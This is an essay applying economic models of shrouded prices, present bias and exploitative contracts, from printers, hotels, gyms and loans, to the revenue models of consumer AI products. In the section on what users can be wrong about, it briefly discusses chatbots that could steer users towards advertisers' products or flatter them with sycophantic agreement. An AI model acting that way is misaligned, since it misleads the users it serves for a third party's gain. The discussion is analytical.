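# How firms exploit naive consumers, and what that predicts for AI systems serving naive users

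## Naive and sophisticated consumers, and how AI products earn money

Behavioural economics, which models how people actually make decisions, includes the study of consumer exploitation, in which firms profit when buyers misjudge a product's full price or their own later behaviour. Many of the early cases involved credit cards, bank accounts and mobile-phone plans. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014), a survey of the field, treated this work as a new topic in the economics of contracts and called it exploitative contracting. The central puzzle is why rival firms often don't point out the hidden cost, since doing so should win them customers. The same puzzle now arises for chatbots and other AI products, many of which are free at the start.

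### The printer and the ink

Cheap inkjet printers with expensive ink are a standard example. Suppose one printer costs $50 and needs $200 of ink over its life, while another costs $120 and needs $80 of ink. The $50 and $120 are base prices, the prices a buyer sees and compares when choosing. The ink is the add-on, a later or less visible charge (or loss) that comes with the product. A buyer who looks only at base prices chooses the $50 printer and pays $250 in total instead of $200.

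She is a naive consumer, meaning a buyer who overlooks part of a product's cost or mispredicts her own later behaviour, and doesn't realise she is doing so. A sophisticated consumer may not know the price of a cartridge either, but she notices that the advertisement leaves it out, infers that it is high, and plans for it. She buys the other printer, or buys the $50 one and prints her long documents at the office.

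A printer manufacturer that hides the price of ink from buyers is shrouding it, and one that reveals the price is unshrouding it. The term comes from a 2006 model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson. In *Shrouded Attributes*, a set of lecture slides on that model, Sarver (2024) stresses that shrouding is deliberate and does not merely reflect the cost of informing buyers. His other examples include hotels that advertise the room rate but not the parking fee, and banks that promote an account without mentioning its minimum-balance fee.

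Exploitation, in this literature, means designing a product or contract so that a buyer's mistake raises the firm's revenue. The firm need not break any law or even end up with a profit. Kőszegi counts a contract as exploitative when the main economic reason for its terms is to profit from the mistake, and he concedes that this distinction is informal and subjective. For example, a credit card late fee may earn most of its money from people who forgot about it or felt sure they would pay on time, but the bank can argue that borrowers would pay late without it. Real contracts rarely contain terms with no plausible innocent use, and Kőszegi leaves open why. Such terms might make buyers suspicious, or firms might fear the regulator.

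### Two kinds of mistake

The printer buyer does not know, or does not think about, what the ink will cost. Other buyers understand the deal but mispredict their own behavior. They know exactly how much the late fee is and wrongly expect never to pay it.

In the models of both mistakes, the firm knows the buyer's tendencies better than she does. Economists usually assume the opposite, that people know themselves and firms have to guess. Assuming that the firm knows more is reasonable when it has data on many customers and each customer has only her own experience.

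Economists usually describe the mistake about oneself with a model of present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to the present. Let u stand for how good or bad each period is for a person. Leaving aside ordinary discounting of the future, she values what lies ahead as

u(now) + β × [u(next period) + u(the period after) + …]

where β is a number below 1. It shrinks every later payoff by the same proportion, so she is patient about trade-offs between two future dates and impatient as soon as one of the dates is today.

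Kőszegi gives the example of a loan to a borrower with β = 1/2. In round numbers, she borrows $100 for a future purchase and can repay either $50 next month or $100 the month after. When she signs, both payments are in the future, so she discounts both equally and prefers to pay $50. A month later, the $50 is due immediately and counts in full, while the $100 is still a month away and counts as 1/2 × $100 = $50. She is now indifferent between them, so if the early payment were even one cent higher, she would wait and pay the $100.

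Whether this surprises her depends on a second number, β̂ (read "beta-hat"), her estimate of her future β. If β̂ = 1/2, she is sophisticated: she foresees that she will wait and treats the loan as one that costs $100. If β̂ = 1, she is fully naive and expects to pay early. A borrower in between, with β̂ = 0.6, expects to weigh $50 against $60 next month, so she also wrongly predicts that she will pay early. In this example, her small error about herself costs her as much as the fully naive borrower's larger one.

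The lender in the example lent $100 and got $100 back, so it made no profit. The borrower still lost, because she thought $100 would cost her only $50 and so borrowed more than she would have at the true price.

The mistakes call for different remedies. A label showing the ink price may be enough for the printer buyer. The borrower has already read and understood her contract. Kőszegi notes that disclosing contract terms is not enough for people like her, because they lack information about their own behaviour.

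### How economists judge harm

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. If a consumer bought the printer, they assume it was worth the price to her. That inference fails if she was wrong about the price. Economists studying naive consumers therefore take the outcome the buyer actually gets and value it by the preferences she would endorse if her beliefs were correct. For present bias, they often use her long-run preferences, the ones she holds when every payoff is still in the future, which means setting β = 1 in the formula above.

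Some object to overriding revealed choice in this way. Economists observe a purchase but have to guess the belief behind it, and a customer who paid a late fee may have had a better use for the money that week. With present bias, it is also not obvious why the preferences people have when they make a plan should count for more than the ones they have when they must carry it out. Regulators will also make some mistakes of their own when they try to correct consumers' mistakes.

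This objection is serious, but its force varies. It has little force in the case of the overlooked charge, because one can show the buyer the ink price and ask whether she would still have bought the printer, without overruling her preferences. It has more force against policies that stop people from doing what they currently want to do. But even the loan is a better case for intervention than it first appears. Given her preferences on the day she signed, the borrower would have borrowed less if she had forecast correctly, so her forecast was an error by her own standards at the time.

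Another objection is that measures to protect naive buyers tend to take money from sophisticated ones, who paid attention and did nothing wrong. Kőszegi replies that pollution taxes also redistribute money, away from would-be polluters, and that economists do not consider this a reason to avoid them. The comparison is imperfect, because a careful shopper does not cause harm the way a polluter does. But it does show that we need not preserve the existing distribution of money just because it exists.

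### Transfers and waste

A buyer's mistake can move money from one person to another, or it can destroy value. Sarver's hotel example shows both. A guest values a room with parking and internet at $120. The room costs the hotel $100, and the extras cost it nothing.

If the hotel has no competitors and all its guests are naive, it charges $120 for the room and $20 for the extras. The guest pays $140 for something worth $120 to her. She loses $20 and the hotel makes $40. The stay still creates $20 of value, as it would at any price, so the guest's mistake only moves money from her to the hotel.

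If a competing hotel opens and a quarter of the guests are sophisticated, competition pushes the room rate down to $85, while the extras still cost $20. A single upfront price covering everything would be $100. Out of every hundred guests, the 75 naive ones pay $105 each, so together they overpay by $375. The 25 sophisticated ones pay $85 each, so together they underpay by the same amount. Economists call this a cross-subsidy, because naive buyers' mistakes fund a lower price for sophisticated ones. The hotels break even. But each sophisticated guest also spends $10 worth of effort avoiding the extras, perhaps by arranging a phone plan that replaces the hotel's internet. That effort totals $250, and it is wasted because the extras cost nothing to supply. The sophisticated guests therefore gain only $125 of the $375 that the naive guests overpay.

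Waste also occurs when people buy things that are worth less to them than the true price, or when, like the borrower, they take too much of something that looks cheap. Some mistakes do no harm. If all the guests in the competitive market were naive, the room would cost $80 and the extras $20, and everyone would unknowingly pay the honest price of $100. Whether a transfer is objectionable depends on who the naive buyers are and who gains from them, whereas waste is a loss by any standard.

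### How consumer AI products earn money

Applying this to AI requires knowing who pays the provider and for what. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* cites a person familiar with the figures as saying that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that this is almost three times the figure of a year earlier. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's revenue sources as consumer subscriptions, sales to businesses, usage charges and advertising.

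Subscriptions are the most familiar way AI products earn money. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The total includes business plans, so the share of users who pay for themselves must be smaller. Anthropic charges $20 a month for the Pro version of its Claude chatbot (inter.capital, *Meet the father of Claude*).

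With usage charges, the customer pays for each token the model reads or writes. A token is a piece of text, often only part of a word. So far, mainly software developers and companies pay this way. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst estimates that businesses account for roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and expects usage charges to replace subscriptions altogether. If that forecast is right, many more people will pay by the token.

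Advertising is newer and growing quickly. OpenAI put its annualised advertising revenue at $1 billion in August 2026, less than 200 days after launch. By early December its finance chief put it at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes's *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $3 billion rate followed Cyber Monday, one of the year's busiest shopping days, and may not last. The $2 billion rate is about a twentieth of OpenAI's annualised third-quarter revenue.

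Commissions, which a seller pays the provider when a user buys something through the chatbot, are the hardest to quantify. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article about OpenAI's first advertising tests, lists e-commerce among the company's sources of revenue. Commissions are also becoming harder to distinguish from advertising, since most ChatGPT campaigns now bid for clicks or outcomes.

The balance between these sources may shift soon. OpenAI wants its staff to put short-term revenue ahead of adding users as it prepares to go public, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026).

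### What a user can be wrong about

A user of an AI product can be wrong about its full price, her future use of it, whose interests its answers serve, and how reliable those answers are.

As with the printer, the full price of an AI product is hard to know in advance. On a metered plan, the bill depends on how many tokens the task uses, which is hard to guess before it is finished. On a free plan, the base price is zero and there may never be a bill, but the user can still lose out, for instance if an advertisement leads her to a worse purchase than she would otherwise have made. The definition of an add-on therefore has to include losses as well as charges.

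When customers misjudge how much they will use a product, the mistake can help or hurt the provider, depending on how it charges. Someone who pays $20 a month expecting to use a chatbot daily, and then opens it twice, is a profitable customer because she costs almost nothing to serve. Someone who underestimates her use gets a bargain on a flat plan, but a higher bill than she expected on a metered plan.

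On the question of whose interests a chatbot's answers serve, financial advisers are a closer comparison than printers, which do not advise their owners on what to buy. Kőszegi describes several models in which firms pay advisers to push naive clients towards expensive products, a practice known as steering. He had the same worry about "choice engines", services that would compare offers for consumers. If sellers pay for the match, the service has much the same incentive to mislead as the sellers do. A chatbot that recommends products and carries advertising is close to such a service. OpenAI says that it labels advertisements and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and that they do not influence those answers. A user who relies on that assurance is not mistaken if it is true, but she cannot tell from reading an answer whether advertising influenced it.

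Mistakes about reliability are the least like those in the older literature. A user may assume that a fluent answer is correct, or take agreement for an independent opinion when the system is leaning towards what she already believes, which is known as sycophancy. The value of these mistakes to the provider is also the hardest to predict. A user who overrates the answers may be more likely to subscribe and slower to leave, but she may cancel once a bad answer harms her.

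## Theory of hidden add-on prices

Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why competitors may not tell buyers about hidden charges even when doing so would cost nothing. Some economists had expected competition to expose these charges. Shapiro argued in 1995 that an equipment manufacturer could attract buyers by cutting the price of its supplies and advertising the cut, and could keep part of the saving as profit.

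### Why sophisticated buyers would force disclosure

Suppose every guest is sophisticated, and ten hotels all leave their parking charges off their websites. Guests can't tell the hotels apart, so they expect roughly the average charge at each one. The hotel with the lowest charge then gains by publishing it. Guests now expect a higher charge at the other nine, which gives the hotel with the next lowest charge a reason to publish too. This continues until only the hotel with the highest charge hasn't published, and guests can infer that its charge is the highest.

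Economists call this process unravelling, and it requires cheap disclosure. When buyers are rational, add-on prices can stay high and obscure while information is expensive to spread, but firms should disclose them once advertising becomes cheap. Gabaix and Laibson had noticed that firms often don't. On Hewlett-Packard's website, the cost of printing a page was more clicks away from a printer's home page than any other fact about the printer, though the company could have moved this information for almost nothing. They also cite an estimate that only 3% of printer owners knew the printing cost when they bought their printer.

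### A hotel with a hidden charge

Their model adds naive buyers and has three stages.

1. Each firm sets a base price and an add-on price, and decides whether to shroud the add-on. Unshrouding is free.
2. Buyers choose a firm. Sophisticated buyers can also prepare to do without the add-on, at some cost in effort. If any firm unshrouds, at least some naive buyers notice, and they then act like sophisticated buyers towards every firm.
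3. Buyers see the add-on price. Those who prepared skip the add-on, and the others pay for it. The price has a ceiling, because above some level even an unprepared buyer would complain, leave or find a way out.

In the example of the competing hotels, each room costs $100 to supply and the extras cost nothing. The extras now sell for $40, the maximum price, and half the guests are naive. A guest who plans ahead can still avoid the extras with effort worth $10.

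The extras bring in an average of $20 per guest, so competition pushes the room rate down to $80. A naive guest pays $120 in total. A sophisticated guest pays $80 for the room and spends effort worth $10, for a total of $90. The average total across all guests is $105, which is $5 above the cost of supply. That $5 is the sophisticated guests' wasted effort, averaged over all guests.

Now a new hotel opens, which Gabaix and Laibson call Transparent. It charges $100, includes the extras, and warns everyone about the charges elsewhere. A naive guest who hears the warning could save $20 by moving to Transparent, but she could save $30 by staying where she is and arranging her own parking and internet, so she stays. The warning therefore wins Transparent no guests. To attract her, Transparent would have to charge less than $90, which is below the $100 it costs to provide the room.

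Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing. Debiasing means teaching naive buyers to avoid the mistake, and here it turns a profitable customer into an unprofitable one. The old hotel used to collect $120 from this guest and now collects $80. No hotel has a reason to debias her, even though she ends up better off.

The old hotel loses $20 on each sophisticated guest, but it can't turn them away because they book the same room at the same rate as everyone else. If it raised the rate, its naive guests would leave too.

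### When shrouding survives

The result depends on how many buyers are naive. Let α be the naive share, p̄ the highest possible price of the add-on, e the cost of avoiding it, and c the cost of the room. If firms shroud, competition sets the base price at c − αp̄, so a sophisticated guest bears c − αp̄ + e. She prefers this to an honest price of c when

α > e / p̄

Above this threshold, shrouding is an equilibrium, meaning that no firm can gain by changing its own prices or by revealing add-on prices. For some naive shares above the threshold, there is also an equilibrium in which firms reveal add-on prices. In the example, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, and half the guests are naive, so shrouding is an equilibrium.

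If only 20% of guests were naive, the room rate would be $92 and sophisticated guests would face a total cost of $102, so Transparent could win them by charging $100. In the resulting equilibrium, hotels charge $90 for the room and openly charge $10 for the extras. At that price nobody gains by avoiding the extras, so every guest pays $100 and nothing is wasted on avoidance.

The threshold also indicates which charges firms will hide. Gabaix and Laibson apply the test separately to each add-on, so a hotel might advertise one charge and hide another. Firms are most likely to hide charges that are high for guests who don't plan ahead but easy to avoid for those who do. Easy avoidance helps keep a charge hidden because it gives educated guests more reason to stay at a hotel that hides it.

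Reducing the share of naive buyers can increase waste and leave other buyers worse off. Suppose a consumer group teaches some of the naive guests, and their share falls from 50% to 30%. The room rate rises to $88. The guests who learned to avoid the add-on now bear $98, including their effort, instead of $120. But the remaining naive guests pay $128 instead of $120, and the guests who were already sophisticated bear $98 instead of $90. Waste rises from $5 to $7 per guest because more guests make the effort to avoid the add-on. Everyone else benefits only if the campaign gets the naive share below 25%.

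The low room rate causes a second kind of waste by attracting guests who value the room at less than it costs to supply. Someone who values the night at $90 sees a rate of $80 and books, though the room costs $100 to supply. If she is naive, she ends up paying $120 with add-ons. Heidhues and Kőszegi, in *On the Welfare Costs of Naiveté in the US Credit-Card Market*, call this a participation distortion and estimate from a simple calibration that it may be massive in that market.

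### Price floors and inferior products

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, hidden charges fund the cross-subsidy but do not raise profits in a competitive industry. If nobody could avoid the $40 charge, the cross-subsidy would disappear, because the room rate would fall to $60 and everyone would pay $100. But the model assumes that nothing limits how far competition can lower the base price.

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) studies markets with a price floor, a level below which a firm cannot profitably cut its base price. The floor is often zero. American mutual funds cannot pay new investors to join, because the law forbids favouring them at the expense of existing ones. A credit card company could pay people to take its card, but many would take the money and keep using another card. The provider of a free chatbot may be in a similar position.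 Suspicion can also create a floor, since borrowers offered an implausibly cheap mortgage may assume there is a catch. Their wariness limits how far lenders can compete on the visible price, even though it seems to protect borrowers.

In a simple example, a bank account costs $20 a year to run and is worth $30 to a customer, compared with having no account. Banks can charge $50 a year in hidden fees that customers can't avoid, and the visible price can't go below zero. Every bank therefore advertises a free account and makes $30 per customer. A competitor can't undercut a price of zero. It could cut its hidden fees, but customers would notice only if it told them about the fees, and then they would learn that they are paying $50 for something worth $30. To keep them, it would have to cut its total price to $30. At that price, it would win the whole market and make $10 per customer.

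Whether that is worthwhile depends on the bank's present share of the market. No firm reveals the hidden charge if, for every firm,

s × (f + a − c) ≥ v − u − c

The left side is the firm's profit, per customer in the whole market, if it keeps the charge hidden. It equals the firm's market share s times its margin, which is the price floor f plus the hidden charge a minus the cost c. The right side is the most the firm could earn by disclosing the charge and selling to everyone, where v is the value of the product and u is the value of doing without it. With two equal banks, each earns half of $30, or $15, by hiding the charge, which is more than the $10 it could earn at most by disclosing it. With four, each earns only $7.50 by hiding it, so one of them discloses it and competition brings the total price down to the $20 cost.

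With a useful product, adding competitors can end the deception. Sophisticated customers also help. They refuse to pay $50 for an account worth $30, so the banks earn nothing from them while hiding their charges, but an honest bank could win their business. With two banks, shrouding breaks down once more than a third of customers are sophisticated. Armstrong and Vickers (2012), in *Consumer Protection and Contingent Charges*, contrast this with markets like the hotel's, where competition makes naive customers subsidise sophisticated ones.

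None of this helps if the product is worth less to customers than it costs to provide. Suppose the account is worth only $15 to customers and still costs $20 to run. The right side of the condition is now minus $5, because nobody who understood the account would pay enough to cover its cost. Every bank then stays silent, no matter how many banks there are or how many customers are sophisticated.

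A better rival product can also keep firms from revealing hidden fees, which lets the inferior product survive. In the earlier example with four banks and an account worth $30, one bank would reveal the fees. But suppose the banks also offer a plain account that is worth $30, costs $10 to run and has no hidden fees. Competition brings its price down to $10, and sophisticated customers choose it. Naive customers prefer the account that looks free, and end up paying $50 for it. If a bank now reveals the fees, its customers move to the plain account, on which no bank makes a profit. So all four banks keep quiet, and they would do the same if there were forty of them.

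The plain account still helps the customers who choose it. It harms the others only if its price is so close to cost that nobody profits from recommending it. Heidhues and colleagues show that a seller with a cost advantage in the better product may expose the deception if that advantage exceeds its share of the profits from deception. Suppose one of the four banks can run the plain account for $4 while the others need $10. It can earn $6 on each customer who switches, but it earns $7.50 by staying silent, so it stays silent. An entrant with the same advantage that sold only the plain account would have no profits from deception to lose, so it would tell customers. If telling them were expensive, though, $6 per customer might not cover it.

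They see Vanguard, an American company known for cheap index funds, as a case in between. Vanguard has spent decades explaining the advantage of low fees, but in 1999 it managed $442 billion and spent only $8 million on advertising, about as much as Kaufmann Fund, which was a hundredth of its size.

Heidhues and colleagues also treat persistently hidden fees as evidence that a product is inferior. Thousands of actively managed funds compete for investors, and if these funds were good value, a small one should gain by explaining fees and then undercutting the others. Since none does, Heidhues and colleagues infer that active funds are inferior. I would not conclude this only from the funds' failure to explain fees, because the inference assumes that one fund can educate every investor at no cost. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic and that costly or partial education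 makes deception more likely to last, so a good product's fees could stay hidden too.

In this model, the effect of a fee cap depends on whether there is a floor on the base price. Banks often warn that if a regulator limits one fee, they will raise another price. Competition would cause this if there were no floor, because each customer would bring in less and the base price would have to rise. With a floor, the banks were keeping the fee revenue as profit, so a cap reduces their profit and customers gain the full amount. A cap may even end the shrouding. If a regulator cuts the $50 fee to $35 in the market with two banks and no plain account, each bank earns only $7.50 by staying silent, less than the $10 it would earn by revealing the fee, so the shrouding ends and the total price falls to $20.

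### Knowing who is naive

In the models so far, firms know how many buyers are naive but not which ones. Companies with data on individual customers may be able to tell. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) examines what happens when firms use such data to make different offers to different people. Economists have long studied firms that tailor offers to what customers want and found that this sometimes benefits everyone, but tailoring offers to customers' mistakes has different effects.

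In one example, a bank with no competitors charges a fee for the account and another for each dollar overdrawn. If a quarter of customers overdraw by $2 more than the others at any given fee, and the bank can't identify them, it charges everyone 50 cents per dollar overdrawn. Once it can identify them, its response depends on why they overdraw.

Customers may overdraw because they value the convenience. They will then knowingly pay more for an account with free overdrafts, so the bank drops the overdraft fee and raises the account fee. The bank keeps the gain, but the overdraft fee no longer deters anyone from a useful overdraft. Alternatively, customers may overdraw by accident, for instance by mistiming a bill. They don't expect to do this, so they won't pay a higher account fee for free overdrafts. The bank can profit from their mistake only through the overdraft fee, so it raises the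 fee for them to $2 per dollar. They then give up all their useful overdrafts and pay $4 for the accidental ones.

Competition does not solve this. If all customers know what they want, competing banks charge nothing for overdrafts, with or without the information. But if some customers are naive, the information makes all customers worse off, while the banks break even with or without it. When a quarter of customers are naive, the net value of the account to a sophisticated customer falls from about $5.13 to $5, because she loses her cross-subsidy. For a naive customer, it falls from about $4.13 to $3. Competition returns her $4 of fees as a bonus for opening the account, but the high fee deters her from overdrafts worth $2 to her.

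An outsider might use overdrafts to distinguish naive customers from sophisticated ones. If heavy users knew they would overdraw often, a bank could offer them a more expensive account with cheap overdrafts, and they would choose it. When overdraft use varies widely and banks don't advertise cheap overdrafts, naivety is the more likely explanation.

Information about which customers are naive is not always harmful. The effect depends on whose behaviour the hidden price distorts. In the overdraft case, the high fee distorts the behaviour of both naive and sophisticated customers. In the hotel case, only sophisticated guests waste effort, and a hotel that could identify them perfectly would offer them a $100 rate with no hidden extras. Competition for naive guests would push their room rate down to $60, so with $40 of extras they would also pay $100. Naive guests would gain $20 each, sophisticated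 guests would lose $10 each, and the wasted effort would disappear. When a car dealer sells useless rustproofing, only the naive buyers' purchases are wasteful. Identifying those buyers changes nothing, because the dealer already offers rustproofing to everyone and sophisticated buyers decline it.

The good outcome in the hotel case would be lost if something stopped the room rate from falling below $80. Hotels would then keep the extra margin, and naive guests would still pay $120. Partial information about which guests are naive can also create waste. If 20% of guests are naive, hotels price openly. But if a crude signal divides those guests into two equal groups, one 10% naive and the other 30% naive, the second group is above the 25% threshold. Hotels can then hide the extras from that group, and waste in it rises from zero to $7 per guest.

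When Heidhues and Kőszegi wrote, direct evidence that firms target naive customers was limited. They expected the practice to spread because firms have the motive and a growing amount of data. They also doubted that requiring customers' consent to the use of their data would help, because naive customers don't foresee how firms will use it against them and so agree too easily.

### Learning and reputation

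Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to buyers who face the same add-on repeatedly and eventually learn to avoid it, as a hotel guest might after paying $40 for parking. Suppose each guest faces the charge four times. If naive guests pay three times before they learn, the share of naive guests needed to guarantee a shrouding equilibrium rises from 25% to 33%. If they pay only once, it rises to 100%, so shrouding is no longer guaranteed. Shrouding is therefore safest for charges that people rarely face or are slow to notice.

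Gabaix and Laibson think that individual fees start out hidden and expensive, then become cheaper as customers learn about them. Hidden fees as a group can still persist, because new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms invent new charges.

A reputation for fair add-on prices may be a stronger remedy for some firms. Ayres and Nalebuff, whom Gabaix and Laibson cite, suggest that firms with high add-on prices are short-sighted and would earn more in the long run with such a reputation. But in the hotel example, guests could believe everything Transparent says and still prefer the $80 room. A reputation for honesty is worth more when the charge is hard to avoid, or when guests don't trust themselves to avoid it.

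Outside advisers such as *Consumer Reports* can educate buyers without having to sell them a room, but they may lack funds, and some advisers profit from bad advice. Gabaix and Laibson give the example of personal finance magazines, which tend to recommend active investing and so keep readers coming back for tips. Disclosure can also fail if guests who read about one hotel's parking charge don't think about parking charges at other hotels. But firms whose add-ons differ have a reason to advertise them, so that customers can find the one that suits them.

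### When sellers gain from sophisticated buyers

Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, find an exception to what the models above suggest, that a seller always prefers naive customers. Their market has no hidden charge. One seller offers the same item to the same buyer twice and uses her first decision to set the second price. A naive buyer ignores this and buys whenever the price is no higher than the item is worth to her. A sophisticated buyer may refuse such a price so that the seller thinks she values the item less and offers her a lower price next time. The seller can't tell which kind of buyer it faces and can't promise to keep prices fixed.

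Suppose a buyer is equally likely to value the item at any amount between 0 and 1. If all buyers are naive, the seller opens at about 0.57, repeats that price to anyone who accepts it, and offers half that price to anyone who refuses. Its expected revenue over both rounds is 0.571, more than the 0.5 it would get from the best fixed price. If all buyers are sophisticated, the seller has to open at 0.30, and even then only buyers who value the item at 0.60 or more accept. Its expected revenue is then 0.45.

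Between these two extremes, as the share of sophisticated buyers grows, revenue falls to a low of about 0.436 when roughly 63% of buyers are sophisticated, and then rises. A naive buyer refuses only when the price is too high for her, so the presence of naive buyers makes sophisticated buyers' bluffs more convincing. When naive buyers become rare, the seller sees through more of the bluffs and can set better prices. Naive buyers still bring in more revenue per head, but past the low point the effect on prices outweighs this.

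The gain from the lowest point to full sophistication is small, about 3%, and the seller would still much prefer to have only naive buyers. It would have reason to educate its customers only if most of them were already sophisticated.

The result also depends on how long the relationship lasts. Earlier work with only sophisticated buyers predicted that, with no final round and fairly patient players, the seller could end up giving the item away every day. Patel and colleagues show that this cannot happen if some buyers are naive. In a natural family of equilibria, the seller earns at least a fixed fraction of what it could have earned by committing to its prices in advance, even if almost none of its buyers are naive.

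## Theory of contracts for people who mispredict themselves

Someone joining a gym can know every price in the contract and still misjudge what each visit will cost her, because that depends on how often she goes. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier modelled this kind of mistake in *Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004). In their model, a firm charges a fixed fee plus a price for each use, known as a two-part tariff.

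### A gym membership

Suppose a gym member has one chance to visit each week. A visit brings her a later health benefit worth $15 and an immediate effort cost, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $20. Her β is 0.6, and a visit costs the gym $6.

On the day, she values the later benefit at only 0.6 × $15 = $9, so she goes if her effort plus the price of the visit is $9 or less. If visits are free, she goes 45% of the time. These are exactly the visits worth making, those where the $15 benefit covers both her effort and the gym's $6 cost. If the gym charged $6 a visit, she would go only when her effort was $3 or less, which is 15% of the time.

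Free visits are also the gym's most profitable policy, whether the member is naive or sophisticated. A sophisticated member knows that she will go 45% of the time, with an average effort of $4.50, so free visits are worth 0.45 × $10.50 = $4.725 a week to her. A fully naive member expects to go whenever the effort is below $15, which is 75% of the time. She therefore values free visits at 0.75 × $7.50 = $5.625 a week and will pay that much for them. Because she also goes only 45% of the time, she ends up paying $12.50 per visit instead of the $7.50 she expected.

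| Weekly amounts | Fee | True value to member | Member's gain | Gym's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive member, one gym | $5.625 | $4.725 | −$0.90 | $2.925 |
| Sophisticated member, one gym | $4.725 | $4.725 | $0 | $2.025 |
| Either member, competing gyms | $2.70 | $4.725 | $2.025 | $0 |

Competition completely removes the transfer from the naive member to the firm by pushing the fee down to $2.70, the average weekly cost of her visits. She still wrongly expects to go 75% of the time, but she ends up as well off as the sophisticated member.

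### The price of a visit

DellaVigna and Malmendier's condition for the most profitable price covers any pattern of effort costs. Let p be the price of a visit, a its cost to the gym and b its later benefit. F(x) is the share of weeks in which the effort is x or less, and f(x) is the rate at which that share grows as x rises. Leaving aside ordinary discounting,

p − a = −(1 − β̂)b × f(β̂b − p) / f(βb − p) − [F(β̂b − p) − F(βb − p)] / f(βb − p)

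The part before the second minus sign is about commitment. A sophisticated member knows that she will be tempted to skip visits she would like to make, so she will pay a higher fee for a lower price at the door. For her, the price is below cost by (1 − β)b, which is $6 in the example. A fully naive member has β̂ = 1 and sees no need for this help, so the term is zero.

The rest of the formula measures her misprediction, the gap between the visits she expects and the visits she actually makes. If the gym cuts the price by a cent, it can raise the fee by a cent for every visit she expects, but it loses the cent only on visits that happen. It keeps cutting until its losses on the extra visits that a lower price brings cancel this gain. In the example, it also stops $6 below cost.

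Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, point out that in the model the same pricing helps a sophisticated customer commit and extracts money from a naive one. A low price per visit is therefore poor evidence that a gym is exploiting anyone. To tell the two cases apart, an economist needs to know how often members expected to go and how often they went.

The two kinds of member get the same price only because the effort costs are evenly spread. If low effort costs are more common than high ones, with the density falling linearly to zero at $20, the gym's best price per visit is still zero for a sophisticated member but about $1.45 for a fully naive one. The naive member then goes 61% of the time, when 70% would be best, which loses about 2% of the value of the arrangement. If high effort costs are more common instead, with the density rising linearly from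 zero, the gym pays the naive member about $1.68 a visit and she goes too often.

Competition returns the gym's profit to the naive member through a lower fee, but it doesn't correct these distorted prices. A rival gym could offer her free visits at a fee that just covered its costs, and she would be better off there. But she judges both contracts by the visits she expects to make, so the rival's looks worse to her.

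### Delayed costs and automatic renewal

When the pleasure comes first and the harm comes later, firms charge more per use than it costs them to supply. At a members' bar, for example, a night's drinking might give immediate pleasure worth anything from $0 to $20 and a hangover worth −$10 the next day. Supplying it costs the bar $2. With β = 0.6, the hangover counts for only $6 in the evening. The bar's most profitable price is $6 a night for both naive and sophisticated members. At that price, a fully naive member expects to drink on 20% of nights but drinks on 40%. If bars compete, they return this profit as a joining bonus worth $1.60 for each night of membership. Credit cards follow a similar pattern, with gifts for joining and high charges for borrowing.

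For both kinds of good, DellaVigna and Malmendier predict that firms will make leaving costly and put charges late in the contract. Suppose a woman no longer wants a subscription that renews automatically. Keeping it costs her $3 a month, and cancelling takes $10 worth of effort. If she waits, she expects to lose the $3 and cancel next month, which counts today as 0.6 × $13 = $7.80. That is less than $10, so she waits. She makes the same choice every month, and after a year she has lost $36 by putting off a task that takes $10 worth of effort.

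When a customer signs up for a subscription that renews automatically, she may expect to cancel as soon as she loses interest. Charges due after that date then hardly affect her choice, so the firm can offer a cheap first month and recover the money later. DellaVigna and Malmendier found contracts that fit their predictions in industries including health clubs, mobile phones, life insurance and mail order. But automatic renewal is also convenient for people who want to stay, so we can't tell from the contracts alone how many customers are making a mistake.

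### Cheap loans with expensive delays

In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) apply present bias to borrowing and let lenders offer any repayment schedule. In the gym example, competition left the naive member as well off as the sophisticated one. But here, as in the earlier $100 loan, the naive borrower loses even though lenders make no profit.

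Suppose a borrower gets one unit of benefit from each dollar she borrows, and repaying x dollars in one month causes her x²/200 units of pain. Doubling a payment from $100 to $200 therefore raises the pain from 50 units to 200. Her β is 1/2, and lenders can raise money at zero interest. A sophisticated borrower takes $200 and commits to repaying $100 in each of the next two months, for a net gain of 200 − 50 − 50 = 100 units.

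A naive borrower gets a different contract:

- She borrows $300.
- She can settle the whole debt next month for about $173, which costs her 150. This is what she expects to do, so she expects a gain of 150.
- Alternatively, she can pay $100 next month and $200 the month after.

When the first payment falls due, she counts the alternative as 50 + ½ × 200 = 150. She is indifferent, and a slightly lower first payment under the alternative would make her delay. If she puts off $73, she owes $200 the following month. The lender gets back exactly the $300 it lent, and her true gain is 300 − 50 − 200 = 50, half of what the sophisticated borrower gets. An honest lender could offer her the $200 loan, but she would turn it down because its gain of 100 looks worse than the 150 she expects from the $300 loan.

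The contract works just as well on a borrower who is almost sophisticated. If β̂ = 0.51, she predicts that the delayed schedule will feel like 50 + 0.51 × 200 = 152, which is more than 150, so she still expects to pay early. In a model with smooth choices, a small forecasting error would lead to a small loss. Here a small error again leads to as large a loss as a big one, because the lender designs the contract so that she expects to choose one option but takes the other, and makes the two options very different. A borrower who underestimates her self-control loses nothing by it in this model.

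A monopolist would use the same repayment schedules but lend only $150. As with the gym, competition improves the terms for signing up but leaves the distortion unchanged.

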